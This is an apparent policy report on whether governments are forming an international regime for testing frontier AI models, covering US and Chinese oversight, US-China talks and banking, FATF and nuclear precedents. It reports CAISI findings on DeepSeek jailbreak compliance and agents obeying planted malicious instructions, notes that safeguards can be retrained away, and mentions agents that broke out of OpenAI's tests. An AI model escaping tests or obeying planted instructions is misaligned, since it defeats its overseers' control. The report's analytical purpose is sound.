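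The share depends a good deal on which companies are counted. Adding Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and Xiaomi, none of which is among the five with agreements, would lower it to 5 of 18. Counting only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models are usually the strongest, would raise it to 3 of 3.

By number of notable models, the five companies' share was below 69% in 2024. The Stanford AI Index listed 40 such models from American organisations that year, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones. The five companies would have 69% of these 58 models if they had built all 40 American ones, but Meta and others built some of them.

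| What we count | Covered by an agreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The three companies with the strongest models | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| American developers in the first table | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Notable models of 2024 from the US, China and Europe | At most 40 of 58 | At most 69% |
| All developers in the first table | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| The longer list of developers | 5 of 18 | 28% |

So "most" is right for American companies and for the strongest models, but wrong for developers worldwide.

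An agreement between an American company and the American government is also a national arrangement, so sharing models with foreign governments is more relevant to whether an international regime is forming. Of the twelve companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have given an unreleased model to a foreign government, and Google probably has too.

### Testing a model without its maker's consent

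Evaluators can test an open-weight model without its developer's consent by downloading the weights and running whatever tests they like on their own servers. A small agency can afford the hardware. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (141 gigabytes each, or 1,128 in total).

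Having a model's weights is in some ways better than the access that companies grant. Evaluators can study the model's inner workings, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and repeat a test as often as their budget allows. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the next model on them. But evaluators get no earlier checkpoints or records of the training. They may also be testing something different from what customers use, because a company can add filters to its online service that aren't part of the weights.

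CAISI published its first assessment of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and compared the results with those of several American models. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Filters that American companies run alongside their hosted models may explain part of that gap. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were given. CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models in the same way.

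These tests are scrutiny, but not cooperation in Keohane's sense. DeepSeek would have published its weights even if CAISI had never existed. Neither the company nor the Chinese government adjusted its policy for the evaluators or promised them the next model. CAISI has no known duty to warn a Chinese developer about a flaw before publishing it.

If open-weight models count, governments can examine the strongest models of nine of the twelve companies, though they may have to wait until after release for four of the nine. American evaluators can download many of the best Chinese models, but Chinese evaluators can't do the same with the best American ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. The US government therefore already has much of what it could gain from a formal exchange of models. It would lose this advantage if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights,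 and Chinese officials have begun to discuss limits on release.

### Who oversees models in China

Chinese developers, by contrast, must assess the security of any generative AI service that could sway public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. These rules took effect in August 2023 and in practice cover most public chatbots.

A technical standard describes the tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It then draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a further set of harmless questions, which test for excessive caution.

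The standard mainly covers content, such as incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a pass is weak evidence about whether a model could break into a company network. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a developer's internal use. US testing for the dangers that worry CAISI is voluntary, and China's compulsory tests before launch mostly cover other dangers.

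Several other bodies share the work. The industry ministry deals with technical standards, the science ministry with research, the commerce ministry with technology exports, and the National Development and Reform Commission with investment. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin wrote in Delo that the CAC had recently called for safety testing, traceable models and protection against loss of control. The CAC and the commission have also sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

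Much of China's relevant expertise is in institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In February 2025 several of them formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association gives foreign scientists a useful point of contact, but it is a group of researchers and has no authority to make a developer hand over a model.

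In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, also signed safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. They promised to test models before release and to set up safety teams. These commitments are not in the first table because no foreign government or company is a party to them.

Z.ai and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, are preparing a newer, more specific plan that would sort models into three zones, according to Delo. Developers could publish green models in full. They would release yellow ones in stages, with access for vetted researchers, and hold back red ones until a review was complete. Nothing suggests that the vetted researchers will include foreign evaluators, but if they did, those evaluators would have the developer's consent, which downloading weights doesn't give them.

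### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Later that year Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

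Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had then gone more than two years without official talks. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, argued that practical cooperation could exist alongside competition. The second attempt went as follows in 2026:

- **May.** Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks.
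- **July.** They hadn't begun. Quartz (2026) reported that officials now expected them before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and that Beijing wanted technical discussions and not political ones.
- **20 September.** Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing didn't immediately accept it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.
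- **25 and 26 September.** After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, with the next exchange due in or by November.
- **10 November.** Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the Reuters report.
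- **19 November.** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.
- **20 November.** Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

The September announcements are the best-supported part of this record because the two governments published nearly identical texts. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House referred to "super intelligence", while China's State Council referred to AI. The White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed on its term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

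The record from Shenzhen is much thinner. According to Chinese accounts, Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out that these accounts don't describe a specific safety mechanism. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared that week. Neither side put the understanding on military decisions in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

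| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| A channel for AI incidents | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| Exchange of practices for testing before release | Bessent expected it | No known confirmation |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent said that the leaders had agreed | Xi spoke of human control in general |
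| Joint work on "moderate regulations" | Trump said that both leaders want it | No known confirmation |

The third row matters most for government testing. The exchange would probably involve methods rather than access to models, so neither government would have to show the other an unreleased product. It would still be the first known cooperation on testing between the two countries with the most advanced developers. But Bessent described what he expected to happen, and neither government is known to have reported that any exchange took place.

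Bessent's account of the military understanding is somewhat credible because it fits Xi's words and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The understanding he describes would cover far more than that statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it as a rule against launching any "major military operation" without a person involved. Without a text, though, nobody can tell which operations are major or what a person must do to be involved.

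### Whether the incident channel works

The channel wasn't working by mid-November. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had discussed it in September, but urgent messages still depended on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters' sources in VOA (2026). An early sign of slow progress came a week after both governments announced the system, when the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described it as something Washington was going to propose. By early December, there was no public sign that anyone had used the channel or finished designing it.

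Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an incident and specifies who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, a hack by an AI agent or a market crash might or might not qualify. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in the same article, gave a good reason to want the channel anyway. If agents like those that broke out of OpenAI's tests got into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would persuade Beijing that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

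The line would also work only if both governments knew what had happened. No federal law requires American developers to report dangerous capabilities or safety incidents to the government, as Lee and Hedlin note in Delo, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. The White House's Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator. In China, the agencies with power over companies often lack the skill to judge an incident. Either government might first learn of a serious failure from news reports.

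Contact in a crisis depends on the other government answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. Partly for this reason, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings on a narrow subject, modelled on an agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular meetings would help officials to know whom to call, but an angry government could still refuse to answer.

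Strained relations between the United States and China did not help the prospects for safety talks at the end of the year. Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thought a scandal over Nvidia chips had probably reduced the chance of talks. She said Beijing could see the Americans fighting among themselves and didn't know whom to talk to. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported that China accused the United States on 1 December of "smearing" its business climate.

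The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December could give Trump and Xi a fourth meeting of the year. Trump said on 4 December that he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026). There is little reason to expect rules on AI from the summit. Sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had hollowed out the agenda. Citing Reuters, myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20* (2026) reported that the hosts didn't invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The possible priorities it lists for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 concern debt, investment and development banks.

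Before the September talks, the United States and China had both accepted the G20's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, produced around a meeting of innovation ministers. Domino Theory took this as a sign of some common ground. Signing general principles is a much smaller step than exchanging test results, but it shows that the American government will sign a text with China on this subject.

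### What each government says about global rules

Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reported that he afterwards told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also announced "joint guardrails" with China. These statements can be reconciled, because Trump rejects rules that many countries would write for American companies but will consider a bargain with the one country he regards as a rival.

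China's stated position is nearly the opposite. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai. A year earlier his government had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based there. Chinese officials describe AI as belonging to all of humanity and object to exclusive groups. This appeals to many poorer countries, and the officials may mean some of it. China also gives up little by taking this position. Common rules would probably slow the leading country most, and China's government isn't known to have offered foreign evaluators any unreleased Chinese model.

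The exclusive group that Chinese officials had in mind in November was Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration refers to "hostile actors" who might steal or smuggle technology but doesn't name China, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

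One of Pax Silica's five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience, though Pax Silica itself isn't a testing arrangement. Six of its ten signatories also belong to the Network of government evaluators. Canada, France, Kenya and the European Union are in the Network but didn't sign. If the working group took up testing, it could draw American attention away from the Network, which includes the EU, the holder of the strongest legal powers over developers. It would also make Chinese participation less likely, since Pax Silica exists partly to keep technology from China.

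### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no company near the frontier and no evaluator able to test one. In 2024, a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of them. Their citizens use the same models as everyone else, and a cyberattack using a leaked or open-weight model could hit them as easily as it could hit an American company.

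In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies in which these countries have a voice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

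The Panel can't test models, demand access to them or prescribe policy in its reports, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could give evaluators a common account of the facts, which Krasner's definition of a regime classes under principles. An official in Kenya or Brazil might more readily accept a claim about dangerous models from a panel that 117 governments had approved than from CAISI, whose instructions include promoting American technology.

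The International AI Safety Report does similar work with a smaller group behind it. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries, including China and the United States, helped choose its advisory panel. The United States reportedly declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026, which left the country with the most frontier developers outside both main international efforts to agree on the evidence.

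### A small club or a broad one

A small group can share secrets more safely and notice sooner when a member breaks a promise. Sharing secrets requires each pair of members to trust each other. The Network's ten members make 45 pairs, while the UN's 193 would make 18,528. Evaluators can't safely compare findings about an unreleased model, or the details of a jailbreak, in a meeting of 193 countries.

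But a club has to contain the right members. Suppose that each of the twelve developers in the first table has a 5% chance, in a given year, of releasing a seriously dangerous model that government testing would have stopped. (The figure is invented.) Without any testing, the chance of at least one such release is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

If five of the companies take part, seven remain outside, and the chance is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. If the five Chinese companies also joined, it would fall to 10%. The calculation probably understates the benefit of the present arrangement, because the companies with the strongest models already take part and account for more than an equal share of the danger. It also assumes that testing works perfectly and that someone acts on the results. Still, it shows how a club can include most leading American companies and leave much of the risk in place.

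By this measure, China would add a great deal, while a hundred more governments without frontier developers would add nothing. China has been absent from the start. It signed the general declaration at Bletchley in 2023 but was not among the governments behind a separate statement there on testing models before release. Those governments were mostly American allies, which made agreement easier but left out China, whose developers' models they would later have to test without permission.

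One argument for broad membership is that a warning about an open-weight model is useful only if it reaches the countries where people run the model and their governments believe it. Those governments have some reason to be suspicious, since CAISI's published assessments tend to cover Chinese models and favour American ones. The findings may be correct, but a government choosing between American and Chinese suppliers could reasonably want a second opinion from someone who isn't selling either. Wider membership also improves the tests, because evaluators from countries where Kiswahili or Telugu is spoken can better check safeguards in those languages.

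These considerations support different memberships for different tasks. A few capable governments could test unreleased models and share the sensitive details, while a much larger group received warnings and helped decide what to test for. The smaller group would need to include China, which would be harder than settling the group's size. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Exchanging testing methods would require much less of either side. Britain's institute and the other members already publish most of their methods, so Chinese evaluators could adopt them without joining any group, and a joint exercise on an open-weight model would not require anyone to share secrets.

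## How other voluntary arrangements became lasting institutions

Officials who start by comparing methods sometimes end up with rules that parliaments enact. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the OECD's system for sharing chemical safety data and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all do much more today than their founders agreed to. The Basel Committee and FATF still have no legal powers.

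### The Basel Committee

On 26 June 1974 German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, in the middle of a business day. Other banks had already paid it German marks and were waiting in New York for dollars that never came. By the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, had set up what is now the Basel Committee, a committee of bank supervisors. It first met in February 1975, according to its own history.

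The Basel Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, set out loose principles for how a bank's home country and the countries where it had branches would share its supervision. In 1982 Banco Ambrosiano of Milan collapsed, and neither Italy nor Luxembourg took responsibility for the bank's Luxembourg holding company. The Committee rewrote the Concordat the next year.

It was harder to agree on a rule for capital, the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. In the early 1980s Latin American governments struggled to repay their loans, and the big international banks had little capital to absorb the losses. But a government that made its own banks hold more capital would have put them at a disadvantage against foreign banks.

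American politics broke the deadlock. Congress agreed to spend public money on the debt crisis but wanted banks to hold more capital in return. The banks objected that they already faced tough Japanese competition, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement, according to a Cato Institute article. After three months of talks, British and American regulators announced a common measure of capital on 8 January 1987. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) noted that international banks had themselves been asking for national systems to converge. Other countries then had to consider what regulators in New York and London might demand of foreign banks.

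The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final Basel Accord in July 1988. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Suppose a bank has 100 million in company loans, which count in full, 100 million in mortgages, which count at half, and 50 million in its own government's bonds, which count as zero. Its risk-weighted assets are 150 million, so it needs 12 million in capital.

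Under its charter (2018), the Basel Committee's decisions "do not have legal force". Members decide by consensus and commit to putting the standards into their own law. By September 1993, international banks in the Group of Ten countries were meeting the Basel Accord's minimum capital requirement. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the Accord, most of them without a seat on the Committee.

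The measure itself later failed. From 1996 banks could use their own models to calculate some of their risks, and a second accord, Basel II, extended this in 2004. If the bank above produced a model that counted its company loans at 60% instead of 100%, its ratio would rise from 8% to 10.9% without new capital. During the financial crisis of 2007–09 many people stopped believing the ratios that banks reported. In 2013 the Committee asked banks to assess the same hypothetical loans and found that an outlier bank's ratio could differ from a 10% benchmark by two percentage points.

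Governments also departed from the rules. *Nationalist bank regulation from the US is the rule, not the exception*, an opinion article in the trade publication GlobalCapital, complained that the United States never properly implemented Basel II. The Basel Committee began reviewing its members' laws only in 2012. Many members tightened their rules during the reviews, but the Committee had no way to penalise the European Union when reviewers judged it "materially non-compliant" in 2014.

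### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. Governments were worried about a drug trade that the United Nations put at $300 billion a year, and none could follow the money once it crossed a border. No single disaster had prompted them to act. FATF began with 16 members and a temporary mandate.

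FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history for its thirtieth anniversary, shows how the group added one instrument after another:

- **1990.** It wrote 40 Recommendations on laws, bank regulation and police cooperation.
- **1991.** Members reported on their own progress. In September, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered for the first reviews by experts from other members.
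- **2000.** It began to publish the names of places with weak controls. It listed 23 in all, and the last came off the list in 2007.
- **2001.** After the September 11 attacks, it added standards on terrorist financing within two months.
- **2013.** It began to grade whether a country's measures worked as well as whether the laws existed.
- **2019.** Ministers gave it an open-ended mandate.

Peer review seems to have worked quickly among the founders of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). By 1993 nearly all members had made it a crime to launder drug money, and the rest were preparing to. Countries outside the group had less reason to act until FATF began publishing its lists. Banks around the world read the lists and either charge more to deal with a listed country or stop dealing with it. By February 2019 FATF had publicly identified 69 countries under its later listing process, and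 44 of them had made the reforms and been removed. Russia and Israel were on the first list in 2000 and later became members.

FATF has an interest in praising its own lists, but independent research supports the main claim. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries outlawed terrorist financing faster than others, especially if their banks depended on foreign business. All this happened without a treaty, and FATF's mandate isn't intended to create "any legal rights or obligations" (*Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force*, 2019). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, provides the group's secretariat.

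Many countries have passed the laws but applied them poorly. In the 2000s FATF's reviewers found that many had taken what its history calls a "tick-box approach". Some supervisors never checked whether banks knew who really owned the companies they served. By 2019, reviewers had rated 44% of the countries they assessed as poor at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and 46% as moderately effective. None had received the highest grade. The researcher Ronald Pol estimated in 2020 that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal money. Such estimates are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but they suggest that governments can adopt a standard almost everywhere and still achieve little of its purpose.

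### Chemical tests that other countries must accept

In the 1970s several governments began to require safety tests on new chemicals. A company that wanted to sell one product in ten countries might have to run the same rat study ten times. Governments also had reason to distrust the studies, because in 1976 American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had tested many drugs and pesticides, had been inventing results.

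On 12 May 1981 the OECD's members adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. It requires them to accept data from a laboratory in another member country if the laboratory follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, which cover matters such as record-keeping and staff training. *Mutual acceptance of data*, a journal article, explains that the OECD's members adopt such decisions by consensus and that the decisions then bind every member. Countries outside the OECD can also join the arrangement.

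Governments accept the data but not each other's conclusions. Two regulators can read the same rat study, and one may ban the chemical while the other allows it. The duty was much easier to agree to because each government kept the right to decide what was safe.

Under the original decision, a laboratory could claim to follow the principles without anyone having inspected it. In 1989 the members agreed to set up authorities to inspect laboratories and audit studies. They limited mutual acceptance to countries with such an authority, according to the Government of Canada. A country that didn't check its laboratories would therefore lose other countries' acceptance of their work.

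By the OECD's own estimate, the system saves €309 million a year. These savings explain why countries comply. A government that rejected foreign data would have to spend money checking new tests, and its own exporters could expect other countries to reject their data too.

Common tests can also become a way to ignore better evidence. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and other scientists criticised how regulators had assessed bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. The regulators had relied on a few industry studies because these followed good laboratory practice, and had given little weight to many academic studies that found harm. Good records show that a laboratory did what it claimed, but the test may still be too insensitive to detect the danger.

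### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In 1946 the new United Nations tried and failed to agree on an international body to control nuclear energy. Countries that exported reactors and uranium instead made buyers promise to use them peacefully, and some sent their own inspectors to check. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. Governments gradually handed the exporters' inspections over to it.

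*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces how the IAEA's safeguards powers grew. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea all worked on safeguards for many years, so they know the system well and are sympathetic to it.

| Year | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|
| 1959 | One research reactor in Japan, with Canadian uranium |
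| 1961 | Smaller reactors and their fuel, under agreements for particular items |
| 1965–68 | Larger reactors, then plants that make or reprocess fuel |
| 1972 | All nuclear material in peaceful use, in states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons |
| 1997 | Places beyond the declared sites, in states that accept an Additional Protocol |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and turned inspection from a condition of particular sales into a general duty. A committee of nearly 50 countries then held 82 meetings in under a year to work out what the inspectors would do. The agency came to measure material by the "significant quantity", the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Inspectors aim to notice within a month if that much separated plutonium goes missing.

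In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme even though it belonged to the treaty and had passed its inspections. Some of the work took place in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*. The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declarations were accurate but had no procedure for finding out whether they were complete.

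The agency's board responded in 1992 by reaffirming its existing power to demand special inspections of undeclared places. When the agency demanded one in North Korea the next year, North Korea refused. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, six years after the discovery in Iraq. By 2020, 54 of the 63 states with nuclear facilities and comprehensive agreements had an additional protocol in force.

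Mayhew (2023) concluded that much of the growth of nuclear safeguards was a reaction to events. The strengthened system soon faced another challenge in Iran, which had concealed nuclear activities of the kind the Additional Protocol was meant to reveal (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the Council's members decide what happens next.

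States accepted inspectors partly because they wanted reactors and fuel. Carlson and colleagues doubt that the IAEA would exist if inspections had not come with help in using nuclear energy.

### Conditions that recur

The table compares the four with a voluntary scheme that faded, the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

| Condition | Basel | FATF | Chemical data | IAEA | UN arms register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
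| Shock | Herstatt, 1974 | None at the start; September 11 later | Laboratory fraud, 1976 | Iraq, 1991 | Gulf War, 1990–91 |
| Founding group | Ten or so rich countries | 16 members | OECD members | Open to most states | All UN members |
| Rule that others can check | 8% capital | 40 Recommendations | Test guidelines | Significant quantity | Seven types of weapon |
| Review of members or laboratories | From 2012 | From 1991 | From 1989 | From the first inspections | None |
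| Cost of staying out | Distrust in foreign markets | Costlier banking | Repeated tests | No reactors or fuel | Almost none |

A shock helps a voluntary arrangement become a lasting institution, but FATF started without one. Shocks mattered more for later and more demanding steps, such as the IAEA's Additional Protocol and FATF's standards on terrorist financing. They also led to change faster where a body already existed. FATF wrote its terrorist financing standards within two months in 2001 because its members already had a method for writing standards.

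A small founding group isn't essential either, since the IAEA was open to most countries from the beginning. But pairs of exporting and importing countries had worked out how to inspect reactors before the agency took over. The United States and the Soviet Union also did much of the work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 they put forward identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they hadn't yet agreed on it.

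The Basel Committee's history shows why a rule needs to be checkable. For 13 years the Committee had only principles for how supervisors should share responsibility. Neither of two supervisors took responsibility for Banco Ambrosiano, yet each could believe it had followed the principles. The later rule set a minimum of 8% capital, so a bank with 7% had plainly broken it. Without outside review, however, banks' risk models diverged for years before anyone compared them systematically.

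The most important condition may be that a country loses something by staying out. The usual pressure had little effect on North Korea, which traded little with the rest of the world and had already accepted isolation. Israel, by contrast, had a modern banking system to protect. In every case where compliance was good, a country that refused would have lost something its own companies wanted.

The table leaves out American support because the United States backed all four arrangements when they were founded. It often pushed hardest for stricter rules, at least for others. So these histories can't show whether an institution could grow while the United States opposed it. This gap in the evidence is serious because Trump has rejected "globalist regulation" of AI.

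### The arms register and the problem of survivors

The war that exposed Iraq's nuclear programme prompted a second arrangement. Iraq had bought large quantities of weapons before it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and many governments thought more openness might have given a warning. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly created a register in which governments would report each year their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and four other types of major weapon.

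The UN Register of Conventional Arms had clear categories and a deadline, and since every sale has a buyer and a seller, anyone could compare their reports. More than 120 governments reported in its best year, in the early 2000s, but fewer than half as many did by the late 2010s. China stopped reporting for about a decade because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan. Nobody reviewed the reports, and there was no penalty for failing to submit one. The register still exists, so anyone counting lasting institutions would include it as a success. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 made similar reports compulsory for its members, but many of those reports are missing too.

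Voluntary schemes that faded get less attention than Basel or the IAEA, which can make the conditions for success seem more powerful than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 new arrangements last and 80 fade. All 20 that lasted followed a shock, but so did 64 of the 80 that faded. Someone who studied only the survivors would conclude that a shock is essential. Yet only 20 of the 84 arrangements that followed a shock lasted, or 24%, barely above the 20% for all 100.

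Many international organisations stall or die. In 2018 the political scientist Julia Gray examined international economic organisations and judged that only about half were alive and working. About a tenth were dead, and the rest were "zombies", which still had offices or meetings but made little progress towards their goals. Four well-known successes are therefore better evidence of how voluntary arrangements grow than of how likely they are to do so.

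### How well the comparison with AI holds

Basel II took almost six years to prepare, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. If AI cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as Britain's institute estimated in February 2026, they would double about 15 times in six years. FATF and the OECD can change individual standards without renegotiating the whole arrangement, which is somewhat reassuring. But even the two months FATF took to act in 2001 would be a large part of the time between leading models.

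Basel and FATF are good precedents for dealing with private ownership, because they work by having governments regulate banks, which are private companies with secrets to protect. But a bank needs a licence and its supervisor can inspect its books by law, while an American AI developer needs no licence to release a model. The banks of the 1980s also wanted an international rule because Congress was about to tighten the national one. American developers have less reason to ask for an international rule as long as they face no federal requirement that their foreign rivals could escape.

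The 1987 agreement between Britain and the United States on bank capital worked because other countries' banks needed to do business in London and New York. Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, and neither has similar leverage over the other. The leading American developers don't sell their models in China, and Chinese companies can publish their models' weights without entering the American market. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging precedent because two hostile powers wrote it together. But it let both keep their weapons and mostly restricted other countries, whereas rules on frontier models would restrict American and Chinese companies.

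A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall that an inspector can find by weighing what remains. Money is a closer parallel because it also crosses borders in seconds, and the poor record of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in catching illicit money suggests that copied models would be hard to track too. The problem is much greater for open-weight models, since inspectors could at least monitor a closed model before it leaks.

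**A unit of measurement.** Evaluators have no agreed unit for measuring how much dangerous ability a model has. Rules need not wait for a scientifically exact one, because the units used in other fields are less scientific than they look. No scientific finding makes 8% the right amount of capital. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled state could build a bomb with about an eighth of the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium, but the agency's inspectors went on using the 8-kilogram figure. Even an inaccurate unit can be useful if everyone uses it and its meaning stays the same. AI tests have trouble keeping the same meaning because a hard test can suddenly become easy for a new model, as happened with Zero Energy.

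### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, and specialists in nuclear policy quickly objected. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British policy institute, replied with *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Ian Stewart, who works on non-proliferation, also doubted that the IAEA was the best model.

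The main difficulty in applying nuclear-style inspection to AI is that software lacks the properties that help inspectors track nuclear material, which is scarce, hard to make and radioactive. Nuclear material also has few ordinary uses, whereas a model that helps a company find flaws in its own network can help a criminal find them too.

Governments could verify an AI agreement by counting chips instead of models. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power can be detected and measured, that governments can deny people access to it, and that very few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2023, Mauricio Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control and thought that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the verification already achieved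 for nuclear treaties.

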